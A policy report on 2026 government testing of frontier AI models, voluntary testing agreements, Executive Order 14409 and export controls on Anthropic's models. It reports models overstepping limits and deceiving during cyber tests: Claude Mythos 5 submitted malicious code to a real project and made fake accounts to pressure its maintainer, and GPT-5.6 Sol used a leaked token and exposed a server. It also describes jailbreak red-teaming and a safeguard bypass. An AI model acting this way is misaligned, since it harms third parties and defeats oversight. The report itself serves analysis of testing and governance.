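| Average step reached, of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks, of 10 attempts | 1 | Not reported | 6 and 7 for the best two |

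One success in ten attempts is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent, so the test establishes that Kimi K3 can complete the attack but not how often it would. The simulated network was also easier to attack than a real one because it had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

The comparison with American models depended on their developers letting the testers switch off the safeguards that customers encounter. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so an ordinary criminal might get more help from it than from a stronger American model. Without the voluntary agreements, the American models' refusals would have made the gap between them and Kimi K3 look smaller than it was.

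CAISI also combines many tests into a single score. A model that leads another by 400 points has ten times the odds of solving a task, so if the weaker model has an even chance, the stronger one would solve it about 91 percent of the time. By this measure, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026 (NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*). Kimi K3's score is less certain because it rests on ExploitBench alone.

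Government testing can provide evidence that a developer's own benchmark results can't, because public test questions tend to leak into training data and inflate models' scores. CAISI wrote its own software engineering test to avoid this problem. NIST reported that GLM-5.2 did significantly worse on that test than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

### UK AISI's access

UK AISI has no statutory power to demand a model either. The institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary and intended to help governments understand the risks of AI and help developers secure their systems. Developers have nonetheless given the institute deep access.

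For the 2025 work on biological misuse, OpenAI gave UK AISI prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models without some of their guardrails, and its internal policy on biological misuse. The testers could also read the written reasoning of the models OpenAI uses to monitor conversations, and OpenAI switched off the system that would have banned their accounts. The teams met about once a week. UK AISI would break a safeguard, OpenAI would strengthen it, and UK AISI would try again.

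The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, techniques that defeat a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. They submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI retrained some of its filters and fixed several settings that had let harmful material pass unchecked. UK AISI judged the safeguards substantially stronger by the end of the testing. Finding a universal jailbreak now took sophisticated techniques and triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they found one.

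The testers were exempt from bans, so that conclusion holds only if OpenAI's monitoring works as well in practice as in theory. The exemption was still sensible, because testers who lost an account every few hours would spend most of their time opening new ones.

The most widely cited British result concerns Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic withheld from general release in spring 2026 because it could find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic instead gave it to selected companies and, after negotiations with the White House, to the federal government. Ball and Frazier report that UK AISI found Mythos could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability. They say a human would need 20 hours to do the same. Both the number of steps and the time match The Last Ones.

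The British result made it harder to believe that Anthropic's caution was a publicity stunt, as some people had claimed. The restriction was Anthropic's own decision and was not caused by the result. In June Anthropic released a public version with additional guardrails.

British access to American models also depends on American politics, and the White House has asked that US agencies test new models before UK AISI does.

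### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, UK AISI tested the hacking ability of a later model, Claude Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards off and internet access on. During the test, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI described the episode in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) and said that no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, published the same month.

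UK AISI then replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. This did not reduce how often it attacked, even though the model, when asked separately, often answered that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also mentioned more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to a situation they took to be real.

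OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, like Anthropic's model, overstepped in UK AISI's cyber tests. OpenAI describes two unsanctioned actions the model took while trying to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In one, it used a login token that another company's agent had left in public view, and opened accounts with outside internet services. In the other, it made a server inside the test environment reachable from the public internet and loaded it with code meant to exploit a known flaw in software on the simulated network, but the setup didn't work.

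These cases change what a testing agreement needs to cover. The public descriptions of CAISI's agreements address access and information sharing, but they don't settle who controls the model's internet connection, who monitors the test and can stop it, or who warns outsiders whose software the model has attacked. They also leave liability unsettled. A government agency that removes a model's safeguards and connects it to the internet is operating the model, so it would be odd to leave the developer solely responsible for the damage.

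The obvious remedy is to test on sealed networks, since the replays suggest that an instruction about who might get hurt cannot replace a barrier. But a sealed network limits what researchers can learn. UK AISI learned that the model would deceive a real maintainer because the model could reach one, and a convincing imitation of the internet is expensive to build. A reasonable compromise would keep the network closed by default and require the developer and the agency to approve each outside connection in advance.

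The incident also gives a reluctant developer a defensible reason to refuse government testing, or at least to insist that testers work on the developer's servers.

### Ball and Frazier's testing period

In May 2026, Ball and Frazier proposed a more regular arrangement in which developers would voluntarily give CAISI any model with materially new capabilities two or three weeks before its general release. If CAISI found that the model endangered critical infrastructure, it would immediately tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps governments and companies defend their networks. CISA could then use existing emergency powers and money to help likely victims prepare.

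They think companies would agree out of self-interest. A developer that skipped federal testing and then saw its model used in a wave of cyberattacks would get terrible publicity. In their example, a company releases a model that is good at hacking days before the November elections, and the losing side blames it for the result. Companies would also prefer a short, fixed testing period to a mandatory review system, even one that courts might strike down. In return, CISA would have to protect what it learned about a model as carefully as it protects the vulnerability reports it gets from private security researchers.

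The emergency powers come from a 2021 law on "significant incidents". These are cyber incidents likely to cause demonstrable harm to, among other things, national security, the economy or public safety. Ball and Frazier assign the decision to invoke the law to CISA's director. In fact it belongs to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who must consult the National Cyber Director and may not delegate it, according to GovInfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security*. The Secretary has to find two things:

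- a specific significant incident has occurred or is likely to occur imminently;
- the other resources available are probably not enough to deal with it.

After such a declaration, CISA coordinates the response and can draw on the Cyber Response and Recovery Fund. The fund pays for work such as searching networks for intruders and fixing vulnerabilities, and for grants to replace insecure equipment. It can support federal agencies, states, localities, tribes and private companies. A declaration lasts up to 120 days, and the Secretary can renew it.

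Ball and Frazier think that the mass release of a model with strong hacking ability would probably qualify. The release would easily meet the harm part of the definition, but "specific" and "imminently" are harder to satisfy. Federal law defines an incident as something that jeopardizes a computer system or its data without lawful authority, and a company doesn't do that by putting a product on sale. The Secretary would have to argue that the attacks likely to follow are a group of related incidents, before anyone knows who will carry them out or against whom. That argument is a stretch, but the legal risk is fairly low, because the declaration would mainly lead to offers of help and it is hard to see who would sue to stop them.

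The size of the fund is a more practical limit. Congress authorized $20 million a year through September 2028, and the powers expire that November (GovInfo). An authorization is a ceiling on what Congress may provide. Even the full amount, split evenly among the states, would give each $400,000 a year, which might pay for a few specialists but not for new equipment in every county election office. However, the law lets the Secretary sign standby contracts with private security firms before any declaration, which may be its most useful feature when there are only days to prepare.

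Ball and Frazier's plan also leaves little time. Testing, the warning and any repairs must all fit into two or three weeks, which is short even for testing alone. If CAISI needed ten days to reach a worrying conclusion about a model due for release in 14, a hospital would have four days to patch its systems, because nothing in the plan would delay the release.

If the reluctant company turns CAISI down, CAISI gets no access before release and may not know that the model exists. After release, CAISI can open an account like any customer, but it can use only the version with safeguards. The company risks bad publicity only if people learn that it declined and something then goes wrong.

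The emergency powers are more robust than the testing because they don't depend on the developer's consent. The Secretary could rely on other evidence, such as CAISI's results for a competitor's model of similar ability. But defenders lose their head start if that evidence arrives after the model is released.

### Strains on CAISI

A voluntary system depends on companies' trust in the tester, and CAISI's leadership changed repeatedly in 2026. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement left after a few months, and the head of NIST now runs the center on an acting basis. The center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press story that ABC News carried in November. That is very little for testing products that companies spend billions of dollars to develop.

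In June, days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the order into effect. The Wall Street Journal first reported the pause, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes that report. Concern was growing at the time that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to continue testing and to share its findings inside the government. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group the work that CAISI was already doing. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston responded that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort".

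There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could help attackers, and a developer may be more candid with a tester that doesn't publish. But the instruction drew criticism from within the president's own party. In a June 30 letter, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser to let CAISI publish as much as possible. He argued that its reports help outside researchers and warn American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models (Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026)). The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued more broadly that cuts to federal agencies and the influence of outside interests had undermined trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI.

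The Associated Press went too far in November when it reported that the center had stopped publishing its research. The Kimi K3 results came out in July, and NIST's publication list also includes an assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a model released in August, and guidance on preparing for incidents during AI training. A draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people with dangerous tasks is open for comment until February 2027. The list has much less on the American models that CAISI tests under its agreements, for which readers have no other independent source.

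The center's name appears as CAISSI in the newest documents, with "Super Intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI, in place of "AI". This is its second renaming in 18 months, but the White House's request that the center's officials report to it informally matters more. Two former officials told the Associated Press about the request, speaking anonymously to protect current staff. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that a center closer to the president might gain influence, and perhaps a larger budget.

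The White House did not answer the agency's specific questions about the center. In a statement, it pointed instead to the president's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks that he had requested from his science advisers. A developer deciding whether to hand over a model without safeguards would want to know which officials will see the results, and an informal reporting line makes that hard to specify in a contract.

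## The 2026 executive order and its classified testing framework

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gave the government a second voluntary route to unreleased models, alongside CAISI's agreements. Security officials run it, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. The test is classified, and the White House has not published the rules for taking part.

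### From Mythos to the June order

The order grew out of the alarm over AI hacking that led Anthropic to withhold Claude Mythos. OpenAI released its own cyber model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, in tiers. In late April both companies briefed a House committee's staff in separate classified sessions, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026).

By early May the White House was weighing several plans. One would have required the Pentagon to test models used by federal, state and local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Another would have given the government a formal role in vetting every new model before it went on sale. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that some officials preferred a weaker version in which the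 government would see new models first but could not block them.

Kevin Hassett, the president's top economic adviser, went furthest in public when he said on May 6 that future models should reach the public only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Claims Journal's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026)). A drug company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, so he was describing a licensing requirement.

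Trump was close to signing a draft with a 90-day review when he dropped it on May 21. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and didn't want to endanger the American lead over China, CBS News reported. The White House never released the draft, and accounts conflict on whether the testing was mandatory. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes it as mandatory. Axios had described it as voluntary, according to Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site. If Axios was right, Trump shortened the review but kept it voluntary.

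The order he signed twelve days later, without a ceremony, allows 30 days. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* notes that press reports treated the shorter period as critical to calming the industry.

### What section 3 sets up

Section 3 gave officials 60 days, until August 1, to build a test and a voluntary framework around it. The Treasury, the Department of War (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA) share the lead. NIST is only consulted. The process has four steps:

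1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark, a set of scored tasks that measures advanced cyber capabilities, and a threshold on it. A model that passes the threshold is a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".
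4. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order is loosely drafted on its most important point, which is who sets the threshold and who decides whether a particular model meets it. It tells the agencies to "determine the threshold" and then says that the NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the White House science adviser, CISA and others. Read literally, this lets the director choose the threshold but does not say who applies it to a particular model. Most commentators assume that the director does both.

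The government gets 30 days before a model's release to trusted partners, as Just Security points out, not before its public release, as many news reports said. If a developer plans to give its model to a group of banks on October 1 and to the public on November 1, the government's access would begin on September 1 at the earliest, two months before the public launch. The order doesn't specify how long the partners' exclusive access lasts, whether a public release has to follow, or when the 30-day period starts for a developer that goes straight to the public.

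The words "up to" make thirty days a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still be consistent with the text. The full thirty days would be long by the standards of voluntary testing.

Access is subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. A developer could not sue under the order to enforce these requirements, because section 5 provides that the order creates no legally enforceable rights. A careful company would want the same requirements in a signed agreement.

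Section 3(c) of the order disclaims mandatory licensing, preclearance and permitting. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights reads this disclaimer as ending the idea of an FDA for AI. The center adds that a mandatory system would need a government benchmark that can show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, and that the same section creates one. Congress could later attach a legal duty to that benchmark.

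The disclaimer is narrow. It provides that nothing in section 3 authorizes a licensing requirement, but it does not prohibit officials from restricting a model under another law, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. That action was hard to reconcile with the order's cooperative tone, but it did not violate its terms.

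### Reviews in June and July

The administration started reviewing models before it had a framework. In late June, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a few partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

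OpenAI complied, and on June 26 it opened GPT-5.6 to a small group whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the change "bad news". According to RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence firm, the company said it didn't believe such a process should become the long-term default, but that cooperating was the best way to reach a wider release. The administration approved the broad launch on July 8, and OpenAI carried it out the next day.

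GPT-5.6 therefore spent 13 days in restricted release. This is the best-documented review so far, but its total length is unknown because OpenAI had shown officials the model's capabilities on an earlier, unstated date. The government also worked with Anthropic on the security of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after the export-control letter. Google said on July 21 that it had given officials its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release (Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

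On June 22, while Anthropic's models were still under export controls, OpenAI released an update to GPT-5.5-Cyber with no visible government restriction. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reported that the update scored 85.6 percent and Mythos 5 scored 83.8 percent on CyberGym, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce known software vulnerabilities. One benchmark can't establish that two models are equally dangerous, and officials may have had good reasons to treat them differently. But they published neither their reasons nor a threshold for restricting a model, so outsiders could not tell whether the difference in treatment reflected security concerns or favoritism.

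The choice of partners caused a separate dispute. Anthropic and OpenAI had each chosen whom to admit to their own early-access programs, Project Glasswing and Daybreak. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use the newest models. An official replied that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies" (Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control*). The order describes a joint selection but doesn't say who prevails when the two sides disagree, so it is compatible with either account.

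### The unpublished framework

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a White House official as saying that officials had finished the framework by the August 1 deadline. White House staff briefed companies on it on August 4. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies attended, according to Forlini's sources. Google also had access to the details, according to an article carried by the AI Now Institute. Attendance does not show that a company joined the testing, and the government has not published a list of participants.

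The White House decided against releasing the document, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It didn't let people at the meeting scan or photograph it either, so even the companies have been working largely from memory. What the public knows comes mainly from people who described the framework to reporters. In Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), they gave these details:

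- A covered model is a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework clearly defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk".
- Open models are excluded, and nothing in the framework restricts them once they are out.
- During the review, models stay in high-security environments, with limits on which employees can use them and detailed logs of who does.
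- Officials from several parts of the administration take part, rather than a single office.

This definition doesn't match the order, which makes coverage depend on a cyber benchmark. The NSA may have a precise threshold, but if so, companies hadn't seen it by September, when a source summarized the government's definition for Axios as "you know what I mean" (*Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, 2026). Companies also didn't know how to start the process or who would examine their models.

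The exclusion of open models is a weakness because a developer can't recall a model once its weights are public. Testing before release therefore matters more for an open model than for a closed one, whose developer can add safeguards or cut off access later.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were as close to release as possible. This makes the results more accurate, because later training can change what a model can do, but it leaves less time to fix what the testers find. The review also comes after much of the developer's own testing, and some of the year's most serious incidents happened during that testing. In July, OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed three similar breaches, and Meta reported one during safety testing, as Nolan (2026) recounts in Fortune. The version of the framework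 shown in August had no process for publicly reporting such incidents.

The government has some reason to keep the benchmark itself secret. Developers could train their models to do well or badly on published tasks, and adversaries might learn from a published threshold which abilities the NSA considers dangerous. These reasons don't extend to the rules on who may apply, how long a review takes and who sees the results. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to regulating such an important technology through "secret, voluntary rules". *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked for publication, and that the preview largely left out open-source developers. A small company that has not seen the rules can't plan a launch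 around them as its larger competitors can.

CBS News reported on September 10 that the framework was still unpublished, and it remained so in mid-October. The administration has since added other measures. Six AI companies signed the voluntary accord of September 29, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its message to the companies as "police yourselves". Ten days later Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. That would fill part of the reporting gap, but the task force would need a statute to compel a company that ignored the demand.

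### The request to test before Britain

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until American officials had reviewed them, according to a Politico story cited by the Russian news agency RIA Novosti on September 24 (*СМИ*, 2026). Reuters relayed the story the next day.

Reports gave two reasons for the request. The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the other reason: "because they're American companies".

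The order's wording also supports this. It gives the US government access before "other trusted partners", so a foreign testing institute that counts as a trusted partner has to wait. But it is unclear from the order whether foreign governments can be trusted partners, and in August the companies' briefings had left that unclear too.

The companies raised no objection, according to *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant that cites Politico. Anthropic then limited the institute's access to Claude Mythos 5.1. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for testing. The request may therefore not explain all of the company's reluctance.

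On October 11 the Telegraph, a British newspaper, reported that the White House had withdrawn the request and that American developers could again give Britain early access. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) attributes the reversal to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. OpenAI, Anthropic and Trump's representatives did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026), so the public account of the reversal rests largely on the Telegraph's report.

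Some headlines called the request a ban, but none of these reports identifies a law behind it. The request still reduced a foreign government's access to at least one important model for a time. Voluntary testing is easy to interrupt this way because a developer with no duty to a tester loses little by dropping the tester when a more powerful government asks.

### Voluntary program or license

Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article in the legal publication Lawfare. Adam Conner runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, and makes the argument at length in its *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In his view, the administration now controls what a licensing agency would: the standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can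 have it. He concedes that no single step created a license. But after the government forced Anthropic's models off the market on June 12, every other developer knew what might follow a refusal. Two weeks later, OpenAI changed its launch plans at the government's request and then waited for approval.

Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but he worries that an administration could abuse its discretion. It could secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee, or approve one company's model while holding back a rival's. He wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override.

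Critics on the right make a similar argument. The Foundation for American Innovation's June 26 post *What Should Be Done* (2026) says that the order is in practice an involuntary preapproval regime and that nobody, including the administration, knows its requirements. Adam Thierer, a libertarian policy analyst, warned about the treatment of "politically unfavored actors" in remarks that appear in the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026).

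The system is arguably still voluntary. The order invokes no particular statute and sets no penalty, and Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop any attempt to turn it into a permit requirement. The release of GPT-5.5-Cyber suggests that the government doesn't insist on holding back every capable model. Companies also have their own reasons to take part. According to Just Security, the largest developers may welcome a process they help to design, because it lends them the government's authority and puts smaller competitors at a disadvantage.

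Both sides are partly right. The order does not create a legal licensing requirement, because a developer can release a model without a review and still comply with it. But OpenAI gave up the launch it wanted, and Anthropic's example probably influenced it, although neither company has said so. The pressure comes from the export-control power. If a court held that Commerce could not use that power to take a model off the domestic market, a developer could decline the next request with much less fear.

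An informal system also lacks the protections that usually come with a license. A licensing agency normally publishes its criteria, works to a deadline and explains a refusal in writing, and the applicant can appeal. OpenAI received a request, so it had no formal decision to challenge.

The order also gives the government less control than a licensing law, which would make it illegal for the reluctant company to release its hacking model without approval. Under the order, the company can choose not to ask whether the model qualifies, and unspoken threats work poorly when officials don't know which company to threaten. If the company did submit the model and it did badly, the order would let officials help choose the first users and warn defenders, but they would need authority from another law to delay the release.

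### Who checks the NSA, and what the benchmark leaves out

The Congressional Research Service reviewed the order in July, before officials had finished the framework. It warned that major developers might decline to take part, that narrow criteria could exclude important models, and that the review might be too short to identify the risks. It also noted that the order doesn't define a covered frontier model and relies on money that agencies already have. Treasury, for example, had not specifically requested fiscal year 2027 funds for the clearinghouse that the order directs it to set up to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. The resources and responsibilities for the benchmark were also unclear. A classified cyber test needs cleared specialists, secure computers and constant updating as models improve, so an agency without new money would have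 to take staff and equipment from other work.

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists policy memo by Mingyan (Iris) Liu, focuses on the NSA director's role. On Liu's reading, the director sets the standard and then decides whether each model meets it, with no qualified outsider in a position to catch mistakes. A mistaken threshold could miss a dangerous model if it is too high, or delay products for no benefit if it is too low.

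Liu proposes that the Department of Defense appoint federally funded research and development centers as independent assessors. These are nonprofit or university-run laboratories that work for the government under long-term contracts, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure facilities and experience with AI and cybersecurity. Because their contracts restrict outside work, they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when authorizing cloud services that an outside assessor has examined. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organization does.

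The proposal would help, because people outside the NSA could find errors without making the benchmark public. But the centers would be more independent of the developers than of the government. The NSA belongs to the Department of Defense, which would choose the assessors and already pays for much of their work. A center that depends on the department's contracts might hesitate to report that a defense agency had set the threshold badly. Congress could reduce this problem by having the assessors report directly to Congress. The extra step would also take time. Liu considers the delay manageable, but it would be harder to manage if the step had to fit within the 30 days.

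The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, and bringing in independent assessors would not widen it. The 2023 order also covered biological weapons. Under the 2026 order, a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold, unless officials rely on the looser definition that leaked in August.

Testers also learn little from a capability score about how a model behaves when nobody has asked it to attack. Two models could be equally good at breaking into a network, while only one breaks into a real company during a test. To tell them apart, testers would have to give both models tasks in which an attack is possible but unauthorized, and count how often each one attacks. CAISI could run such tests, or tests for biological risks, under its own agreements with developers, but only on the models they choose to provide.

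## The export-control letter to Anthropic, June 2026

On June 12, 2026, ten days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreign person could use its two newest models. Anthropic switched both off for everyone the same day. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the US government had never before used export controls to pull a commercial AI product off the market. The controls lasted 18 days. They let officials stop a model that worried them, which no voluntary agreement allows, but several export-control specialists doubt the legal theory behind them.

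### From release to withdrawal and back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong protections against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer protections and was available only to a small group of partners, for defensive security work.

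The US government, UK AISI, private organizations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A person close to the company also told Reuters that the government had approved the release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). That claim rests on one anonymous source, and no law required such an approval.

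Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around the safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, about the research (Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*). Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, and had less than 90 minutes to comply.

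Lutnick required the company to apply for an individual license before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). A foreign person here is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the letter also covered some Anthropic employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply.

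The shutdown interrupted government testing as well as business. UK AISI was evaluating the models when it lost access, The Next Web reported. Trump refused British prime minister Keir Starmer's request for an exemption.

Commerce lifted the restriction in two steps. In the first, on June 26, Lutnick allowed organizations on an attached list, and their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5. He also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 remained restricted, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)).

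On June 30 he wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a license for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Access to both returned on July 1. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, lists the three commitments that Lutnick recorded in return. Anthropic would:

- look for security risks proactively and deal with them;
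- work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases;
- tell the government about malicious activity.

Commerce kept the right to bring back the license requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments".

### How serious was the bypass?

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused because it put its consumer product ahead of safety.

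Anthropic described a much smaller problem. On June 12 it said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It said the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. By June 30 the company had studied Amazon's report and added that, in one case, Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit a flaw. But it said less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration.

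This comparison is the best public evidence in the dispute. If it is accurate, the bypass gave an attacker only what other products already offered. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, had a lot of money at stake, and covered only the tasks in Amazon's report. A bypass that gets a model to do one forbidden task may get it to do worse ones, and Anthropic describes the model underneath Fable 5 as better than any other at finding and exploiting flaws. The company maintains that the bypass did not expose this greater ability.

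More than 80 security professionals had signed an open letter asking for an end to the restrictions when Reuters reported on it, and the number later passed 120, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. The government had not publicly explained its concern by June 24.

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases. The new classifier also raised more false alarms during ordinary programming. Anthropic also reported that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic described CAISI's view accurately, that is awkward for Commerce, because the department acted while the old safeguards were in place.

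### How the law works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main statute on the export of dual-use items, which are civilian products with military uses. BIS applies it through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR cover physical goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, produce or use an item. A company may need a license if the item is on a published list, or if the buyer or intended use is restricted.

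In an is-informed letter, BIS tells one company that a specified export now needs a license. The requirement applies immediately, without the public comment period that a general rule usually involves. BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The letters often precede public restrictions, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

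Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds Lutnick relied on. One is a section of the 2018 Act that authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The other is a rule in the EAR against exports that carry an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

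The military-intelligence rule fits the letter poorly. The models' reported hacking ability gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, as Mayer Brown acknowledges. But a risk that Chinese military intelligence might use a model doesn't obviously justify requiring a license for a programmer in Toronto. The firm found no precedent for using this rule to cover every foreign person, whatever the country or use.

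The letter applied to people inside the United States through the rule on deemed exports. When a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on American soil, the EAR treat the release as an export to that person's country. An engineer who shows a controlled chip design to an Indian colleague in Texas has, under this rule, exported the design to India. Congress and BIS had in mind people like that colleague, whose nationality the employer knows from hiring papers.

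An AI company usually doesn't know its users' nationality. It can block foreign internet addresses, but an address does not show whether a person in Texas holds an American passport. Many users also reach the model through another company's product. If an American hospital builds Fable 5 into its record-keeping software, for example, Anthropic sees requests from one hospital account and can't tell which employee typed them or whether that employee is on a work visa. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points to the same difficulty with automated agents and internal tools that pass prompts to a model.

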